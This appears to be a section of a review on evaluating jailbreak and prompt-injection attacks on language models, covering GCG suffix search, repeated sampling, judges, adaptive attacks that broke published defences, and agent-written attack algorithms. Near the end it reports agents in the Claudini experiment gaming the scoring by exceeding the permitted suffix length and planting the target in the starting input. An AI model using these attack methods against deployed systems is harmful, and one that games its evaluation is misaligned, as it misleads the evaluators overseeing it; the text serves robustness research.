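A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary of roughly 30,000 to 150,000 entries. An attacker can replace one token with another but can't change a token slightly, so PGD's small steps have no direct counterpart. Text also has no natural perturbation budget. *AdversariaLLM* (2025) points out that realistic attackers control almost all of their own message, so limiting how far it can differ from an original text is of little use. Evaluators instead limit the length of the added text and the attack's computation.

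The standard gradient attack, greedy coordinate gradient search (GCG), adds a short string of tokens, called a suffix, to a request. At each step it uses the gradient to shortlist replacements for each token in the suffix, tests a random sample of these single-token swaps, and keeps the suffix with the lowest loss. The gradient describes only very small changes, and swapping a token is a large one, so GCG has to run the model on every sampled candidate to measure how the swap affects the loss.

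*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini et al., 2025) reports that GCG usually takes 500 steps, with 512 candidates each, to optimise a suffix of only 20 tokens. That is 256,000 candidates for a single request, but they cover very little of the search space. A vocabulary of 30,000 tokens allows more than $10^{89}$ possible suffixes, and each step tests under 0.1% of the 600,000 ways to change one token.

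A GCG run is at a local optimum when no single-token replacement in the suffix lowers the loss. Confirming this could take 600,000 forward passes, whereas PGD's stationarity test, FOSC, takes almost no extra computation. Even then, changing two tokens together might lower the loss, and there are about 170 billion ways to do that.

### Low loss without success

GCG needs a loss it can compute from the model's probabilities, and "harmful" is not such a quantity. It therefore picks an agreeable opening for the reply and makes that opening more likely. If the opening consists of the tokens $t_1,\dots,t_T$ and $x$ is the whole input including the suffix, the loss is

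$$L(x) = -\sum_{i=1}^{T}\log p(t_i \mid x, t_1,\dots,t_{i-1})$$

The attack lowers this loss, but as with cross-entropy on images, the lowest loss does not always mean a successful attack. Suppose one suffix produces the chosen opening 60% of the time, but the model usually then refuses, so only 6% of all replies give a harmful answer. Another suffix produces that opening only 5% of the time, but the model often complies using a different opening, and 20% of all replies give a harmful answer. The losses are 0.51 and 3.00, so GCG keeps the first suffix, although the second is more than three times as effective.

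In *Sampling-aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models*, Beyer, Scholten and colleagues (2025) measured how replies change during GCG runs. The replies fell roughly into three groups: refusals, compliant but useless answers, and harmful answers. GCG made refusals rarer but hardly made the other replies more harmful. A version of GCG that rewards harmful replies directly showed much the same pattern, so the pattern doesn't seem to arise just because the chosen opening rewards only compliance. The group does not know why it persists.

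The mismatch between the loss and the attacker's goal largely disappears when the attacker wants an exact string. Some prompt-injection tests count an attack as successful if the model outputs a particular word, so a loss built from that word measures nearly what the attacker wants.

### One reply or fifty

A language model normally chooses each token at random according to the probabilities it assigns, so the same prompt can produce a refusal one time and a harmful answer the next. Many evaluations avoid this randomness by taking a single greedy reply, in which the model always chooses the most likely token. They therefore miss a harmful answer that appears in one of 30 sampled replies.

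Beyer and colleagues attacked four open models with GCG, using 100 harmful requests. They counted an attack on a request as successful if any reply scored above 0.5 for harm on a 0-to-1 scale. The table gives the attack success rates.

| Model | 5 steps, 1 reply | 5 steps, 50 replies | 250 steps, 1 reply | 250 steps, 50 replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 11% | 44% | 20% | 87% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 22% | 46% | 37% | 79% |
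| Llama 3 8B with Circuit Breakers | 1% | 7% | 2% | 11% |
| Llama 2 7B, "deeply aligned" | 0% | 4% | 4% | 52% |

Circuit Breakers is a training method meant to block harmful output. The "deeply aligned" model was trained to return to refusing even after an agreeable start. Gemma looks more robust than Llama 3.1 with 250 steps and one reply, but less robust with 50 replies, because it gives harmful answers rarely but to many different requests.

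Sampling replies also takes little computation. One GCG step took about 92 times as much as one reply of 256 tokens. On Llama 3.1, five steps and 50 replies therefore used about a forty-fifth as much computation as 250 steps and one reply, and broke more requests. The short search contributed little to this result. When Beyer and colleagues sampled 50 replies to the requests without any suffix, they also broke 46%. An evaluator who samples repeatedly needs this baseline, for the same reason that evaluators of randomised image classifiers resubmit the unchanged image.

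On some models, sampling more replies can't replace a longer search. With 50 replies per request, the attack on the "deeply aligned" model succeeded on 4% of requests after five steps and 52% after 250. An evaluator who varied only the number of steps or only the number of replies would have seen almost no effect.

### Scoring every step

Most evaluation software tests only the last prompt of a run or the one with the lowest loss. The *AdversariaLLM* toolbox, which implements twelve attacks, queries the model with the current prompt at every step and can sample several replies each time. This avoids a text version of silent success, in which the attack finds a working prompt but returns a different one. The toolbox also records when the attack first succeeded on each request, so the evaluator can check whether the attack was still succeeding on new requests when it reached its limit.

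A success curve that counts a request as successful from its first harmful reply onwards can rise even if the attack never improves the prompt, because every step draws another random reply. If each reply has a 2% chance of being harmful, the curve climbs from 18% after ten steps to 87% after 100.

To separate the two effects in five attacks, Beyer and colleagues sampled 50 replies to the prompt from each step and compared the success rate with that of the first step. Prompts improved consistently only in GCG and, to a lesser extent, in PAIR, where a second language model rewrites the request after each attempt. For the other three, most of the benefit of a longer run came from having more chances to succeed. One of these, AutoDAN, had little room to improve on two of the models because its starting prompts already worked very well.

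The evaluator must also check that the attack used a valid input. GCG works on tokens, but a user of a hosted model can send only text, and some token sequences can't be produced from any text. This can happen where the suffix meets the words next to it, because the tokenizer may merge tokens across that boundary. A success with such a sequence is as invalid as an image that exceeds the perturbation budget. In 3,000 GCG runs, the toolbox's check rejected 2% more candidates than earlier software did, and the extra rejections affected 94% of the runs.

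A stricter check, together with other corrections to the handling of tokens, raised GCG's success rate by up to 28% on some models, although a stricter check alone should lower the rate or leave it unchanged. The earlier errors had on balance weakened the attack, so the models had looked more robust than they were. The software also affected greedy replies, which should be repeatable. When standard code generated Llama 3.1 8B's replies in batches, only 19% matched those generated one prompt at a time. The toolbox's own code raised this to 71%.

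The last source of error is the judge, the language model that decides whether a reply is harmful. An image evaluator can confirm a misclassification by checking the label, so an attack's success rate is a reliable lower bound on the model's vulnerability. A judge, however, can miss harmful replies or flag harmless ones. If it flags 1% of harmless replies, it has about a 39% chance of flagging at least one in a set of 50. The toolbox's companion package contains 13 judges from earlier work, and two papers that used different judges may not be measuring the same thing. Nasr and colleagues add that a search can exploit a judge's mistakes, and they checked all their own attacks by hand.

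### Twelve defences under scaled-up attacks

Nasr and colleagues argue that tests of language-model defences had become weaker than those of image defences a decade earlier. Developers either replayed a fixed list of known attack prompts or ran a general-purpose attack such as GCG with little computation and without adapting it to the defence. In October 2025 the group published attacks on twelve defences, with success rates above 90% against most of them. Most of the papers that introduced the defences had reported rates near zero.

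All the attacks run in a loop that proposes new prompts, scores them, keeps the best and uses the scores to improve the next proposals. The group used four kinds:

- gradient attacks, which work on the tokens;
- reinforcement learning, in which a language model writes prompts and the attack updates its weights according to their scores;
- evolutionary search, in which a language model suggests changes to the best prompts so far;
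- people, more than 500 of whom took part in an online competition.

The table gives the results for seven of the defences.

| Defence | Approach | Attack | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | marks the trusted text | search | above 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | repeats the user's request after the untrusted text | search | above 95% |
| RPO | adds an optimised protective prompt | reinforcement learning; gradient | 98%; 96% |
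| Circuit Breakers | further training | reinforcement learning | 100% |
| StruQ | further training | reinforcement learning | every case tested |
| Meta-SecAlign | further training | search | 96% |
| MELON | runs the agent twice and compares its actions | search | 76%; 95% with knowledge of the defence |

The fixed attacks that come with AgentDojo, a benchmark of office-style tasks for AI agents, had success rates as low as 1% against the first two defences. Meta-SecAlign's developers had reported a 2% attack success rate on the same benchmark. These rates can't be used to rank the defences, because the group followed each paper's own test where it could and picked the attack it expected to work best.

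Results for the Circuit Breakers defence show how much the choice of attack can matter. Beyer and colleagues ran GCG for 250 steps and sampled 50 replies per request, but the attack succeeded on only 11% of requests. Another group's reinforcement learning attack succeeded on all of them. The two groups used different judges and budgets, so the rates are not strictly comparable, but no reasonable increase in GCG's steps or replies looked likely to close the gap. When an attack's success rate levels off at 11%, evaluators cannot tell from its curve that another method would reach 100%.

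Although the gradient attack did well against RPO, Nasr and colleagues still consider gradient attacks on text unreliable, because the search space is large and small changes in wording have large, unpredictable effects. They generally recommend methods that work on the text directly. Since it is normal for a gradient-free attack to beat a gradient attack on a language model, that result is no longer a useful warning sign of gradient masking.

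The automated attacks had not finished the search either. On a selected set of scenarios and defences, the evolutionary search succeeded 69% of the time, while the human participants collectively succeeded every time. Almost a third of those scenarios would therefore have looked safe to an evaluator who relied on the program. This doesn't show that a person is a better attacker than a program for the same effort, because hundreds of people trying different ideas is a much larger effort than one automated run.

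### Claudini: an automated outer loop

In these evaluations, people still chose and tuned the attacks. *Claudini* (2026) describes an experiment in which an AI agent, usually Claude Opus 4.6, took over this work. The agent started with the code and results of 33 published attacks. It then repeatedly wrote a new variant, ran it within a fixed compute budget, read the results and decided what to try next. The agent wrote the algorithms that search for attack prompts, not the prompts themselves.

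In the main experiment, each target was a sequence of ten random tokens, and the attack had to find 15 input tokens that made the model output it. The targets had no meaning or harmful content, and no phrase would help elicit them, so a low loss had to come from good optimisation. Each run was limited to $10^{17}$ arithmetic operations (FLOPs). A forward pass takes about two operations per parameter and token, so this allows a little under 300,000 passes through a model with 7 billion parameters, roughly as many as GCG's usual 256,000 candidates.

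The agent ran 100 experiments on five random targets, switching to a second model and then a third as progress slowed. For comparison, the researchers tuned each of the 25 best published attacks for 100 trials with Optuna, a program that searches for good settings. The table gives losses on one of the models, Qwen-2.5-7B, for the targets used in development and for new ones.

| Attack | Loss on development targets | Loss on new targets |
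|---|---|---|
| Strongest published attack, default settings | 3.78 | 4.02 |
| Same attack, tuned with Optuna | 1.70 | 2.45 |
| Best version by Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.12 | 0.26 |
| Best version by Kimi K2.6 | 0.28 | 0.24 |

The tuned baselines overfitted. As tuning went on, their loss on the development targets kept falling while their loss on new targets stalled. About three quarters of the improvement in the second row carried over to new targets, but anyone following only the development loss would have thought the attack was still getting stronger.

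Tuning an attack directly on the test requests is as legitimate as tuning one on test images. But if an evaluator tunes an attack on a few requests, gets excellent results, and then uses the same settings on hundreds of others, the attack may be much weaker on those. The model will then look more robust than it is.

The agent had the advantage of developing its attacks on three models, while Optuna used one. This can't explain the whole gap, because the agent had already beaten the best tuned baseline by its sixth experiment, when it was still working on the first model.

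The researchers then tried the attacks on Meta-SecAlign, a model trained to resist prompt injection. None of the attacks had been designed for this model or this task. The goal was to make the model output a fixed word instead of answering each of 50 ordinary instructions. On the 70-billion-parameter version, the best attacks by Claude and Kimi succeeded on all 50, while the best tuned earlier method succeeded on 41 (82%). If a new attack and the earlier method were equally strong, all nine instructions on which their results differed would favour the same side only about 0.4% of the time. On the 8-billion-parameter version, Kimi's attack reached 92% and Claude's 84%. Attacks on the larger model had ten times the compute, but each pass through it took almost nine times as much, so the number of passes was similar.

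These results suggest that gradient attacks on text can be reliable enough to be useful, at least when the attacker wants an exact string. The tests with random targets and a fixed word do not show whether the new attacks would do as well on requests where the chosen opening is only a stand-in for harm.

An automated outer loop can also stop early. Most of the agent's progress came from combining published attacks and adjusting their settings, and its few new ideas were mostly ways to escape local optima. Claude's best development loss was 0.12 when it started with the whole library, but 2.12 when it started with GCG alone, even with internet access. The search therefore depends heavily on attacks people have already invented, as did Yao and colleagues' tool for image classifiers.

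Agents also exploited the scoring. Late in one run, Claude lengthened the suffix beyond the permitted size, tried many random seeds and started each attempt from the previous best answer. The development loss fell sharply, but the attack did no better on new requests. A GPT-5.5 agent placed the target in the attack's starting input, which gave the lowest loss of all on new random targets (0.04), but the resulting attack did worse than the tuned baseline on Meta-SecAlign. Evaluators should therefore enforce the limits in their own script and take the final score from a task the agent has not seen.

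*Claudini* recommends such agent-driven attacks as the minimum test for any new defence. This is reasonable when the evaluator can access the model's weights, which these attacks require. A defence that withstands them still hasn't been tested against human attackers like those in Nasr and colleagues' competition.

### AutoAdvExBench: can agents break published defences?

*AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark on image classifiers, gives a rough idea of how far an agent can be trusted to carry out the outer loop alone. The agent receives a defence's paper and code and has to produce adversarial images that break the defence. A script can measure the classifier's accuracy on these images, so no judge is needed.

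According to the first version of their paper, Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) filtered more than 600,000 papers down to 211 suitable defences with public code. They could run the code for 46 of those papers, which gave them 51 real-world implementations. The other 24 of the 75 defences come from a course on evaluating robustness and are published defences rewritten as simply as possible.

| Agent | Course exercises broken | Real-world defences broken |
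|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 75% | 13% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 79% | 30% |
| Best ensemble of agents | 87% | 37% |

The two Claude models did almost equally well on the exercises, but the newer one broke more than twice as many real defences, so success on tidy code doesn't reliably predict success on research code. These scores, from July 2025, are the latest published, and the agents tested are now well out of date.

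Some of the defences that the agents failed to break already had published attacks. An agent's failure is therefore weak evidence of robustness unless the same agent has broken comparable defences. The group also warns that its version of a defence may use poor settings, so breaking it does not prove that the original fails.

### How much computation should the attacker get?

For images, the perturbation budget limits the attacker, so true robust accuracy has a definite value regardless of how much computation the attack uses. A text attacker has no such limit, so the measured robustness depends much more on how long the evaluator runs the search. Researchers disagree about how to handle this dependence.

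Nasr and colleagues want to know whether a defence works, not how much effort it takes to break. As is usual in security research, they assume that the attacker knows the design and has plenty of computing power, so that the result reflects the defence and not the attacker's limitations. They accept a defence that relies on computational difficulty if breaking it, as with cryptography, would take more computation than current technology can deliver, but not if a cluster of GPUs can break it in 24 hours.

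*Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026) draws on a different tradition in security, which rates a system by the effort needed to break it. Real attackers have limited resources and weigh the effort of an attack against its reward. A defender can therefore succeed by making attacks take more effort than they are worth, even if they all remain possible. On this view, a model broken on the first attempt should not get the same score as one broken on the tenth.

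Menon and Cheng (2026), in *Beyond Attack Success Rate*, also assume that each further call to a deployed model gives its operator another chance to notice and stop the attack. The number of calls therefore matters even when computation is unlimited.

#### A published budget curve

Ehghaghi and colleagues plot the share of requests broken against the average computation spent per request. After $\lambda$ steps, that average is

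$$\bar C(\lambda)=\frac{C_1(\lambda)+\dots+C_N(\lambda)}{N}$$

where $N$ is the number of requests and $C_i(\lambda)$ is the computation spent on request $i$ by then. The attack on a request ends at its first success, so its cost stops growing there. The group ran up to ten steps on 200 harmful requests and repeated everything with ten random seeds. The table compares Qwen3-4B with a version that had extra safety training. Costs are the average computation at which half of the requests had broken, in TFLOPs, or trillions of operations. The template attack picks at random from eight fixed ways of disguising a request.

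| Attack | Qwen3-4B: broken after 10 steps | Cost to break half | With safety training: broken after 10 steps | Cost to break half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 36% | not reached | 67% | 189.0 |
| PAIR | 98% | 31.3 | 75% | 44.8 |
| Templates | 86% | 21.2 | 83% | 24.5 |

The two curves for PAIR cross, with the ordinary model more robust at small budgets and the safety-trained model more robust at larger ones. A single success rate would not show that the ranking depends on the budget, which is the best argument for publishing the whole curve.

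The curves also show why the compute needed to break a model has to be measured with the attack that needs the least. In the same study, going from 0.5 to 7 billion parameters in the Qwen2.5 family raised the compute needed for GCG twentyfold, from 20.0 to 399.7 TFLOPs, but raised it only from 8.2 to 22.8 TFLOPs for the template attack. An attacker can use the templates, so the larger model took less than three times as much compute to break.

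"Not reached" in the first row means only that ten steps were not enough. At 128 candidates per step, GCG tried 1,280 in total, or 0.5% of its usual 256,000. Ehghaghi and colleagues record the computation needed in such cases as infinite, which implies that the attack could never succeed, although the search may have stopped too early. The ten-step limit also weakens their finding that suffixes built on a small model and reused on a larger one levelled off at 15% success. They conclude that more computation would not have helped, but a longer search might have built better suffixes.

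The absolute running times support Nasr and colleagues' position. Ten steps of GCG on 200 requests took 3 to 10 hours on one GPU, or about one to three minutes per request. None of the differences in the table would delay a determined attacker for long, though they could matter to someone who sends thousands of requests or has only a casual interest.

#### Discounting success by effort

Menon and Cheng's metric, from October 2026, turns effort into a penalty. If $S_i$ is 1 when the attack on request $i$ succeeds and 0 otherwise, $K_i$ is the number of calls after the first, and $N$ is the largest number allowed, the score for that request is

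$$Z_i=\max\Big\{0,\;S_i-c\,\Big(\frac{K_i}{N}\Big)^2\Big\}$$

with $c=0.2$. A success on the first call scores 1, one halfway through the budget scores 0.95, and one at the very end scores 0.8. The discounted success rate is the average of these scores. On three models, it was 7.0 to 8.7 points below GCG's ordinary success rate and 3.4 to 12 points below PAIR's.

PAIR's ordinary success rates were 17%, 31% and 60%, and its discounted rates were 13.6%, 24.8% and 48%, exactly 80% of the ordinary rate in each case. Every success received the largest possible penalty, as one would expect if the program always used all 20 steps. The discount therefore reflects a missing stopping rule and does not measure how soon PAIR succeeded.

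The penalty also depends on the limit. A success that takes 20 further calls loses 0.2 if the limit is 20, but only about 0.001 if it is 250, although the operator had the same number of chances to notice the attack. For GCG, the metric uses the step with the lowest loss, which need not be the first success. The premise about detection is sound, but it applies only to calls the operator can see. GCG requires the model's weights, so an attacker could do all the searching on a private copy and contact the deployed system once.

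Menon and Cheng recommend publishing the discounted rate next to the ordinary one, which at least lets readers ignore the penalty. A curve of success against visible calls would give readers the same information without choosing $c$ or $N$ in advance.

#### What each reading needs

An attacker with unlimited computation could try every possible message, and few models that accept free text would withstand that. Nasr and colleagues avoid this problem by setting the limit at cryptographic difficulty, which is itself a measure of effort. The two sides are therefore closer than they seem, and disagree mostly about whether effort far below that limit should count towards robustness at all.

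Measuring the effort needed to break a model does not solve the problem of unfinished searches. The effort required by the most efficient known attack is an upper bound on the least effort any attack could require, just as robust accuracy under attack is an upper bound on true robust accuracy. When someone finds a better algorithm, as the agents in *Claudini* did, existing models immediately take less effort to break.

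For a reader who wants to know whether a defence works at all, a report has to state:

- which attacks the evaluators tried and how they adapted them to the defence;
- what the attacker knew about it;
- the best success rate from all attacks combined;
- whether that rate was still rising when the search ended.

A reader interested in effort needs to know how much was spent before the model first complied with each request, and the limit for requests it never complied with. Evaluators should report calls to the deployed system, computation on a private copy and the sampling of replies separately, because they use different resources. Any reader also needs the number of replies per prompt, the judge, the stopping rule and the success rate of the requests when no attack is applied. A log of every attempt contains most of this, so an evaluator can serve readers with different interests from a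 single run.

Some recent defence papers supply part of it. *RATION* (2026), which proposes access controls for AI agents, tests them against an attacker who has a description of the defence and can run the agent up to 200 times per task, stopping at the first success. It also warns that the competing defences did not face attacks designed for them, so their results may look too good.

*APEX* (2026) reports success rates before and after adapting the attack. The rate rose from 41% to 86.25% on an undefended agent and from 12.5% to 29.5% on MELON, but stayed at 0% on the paper's own defence. That 0% may overstate the defence's robustness, because the attack was probably far from the strongest available. Nasr and colleagues reached 76% against MELON without knowing how it worked and 95% when they did, though they used a different benchmark, which may explain part of the gap.
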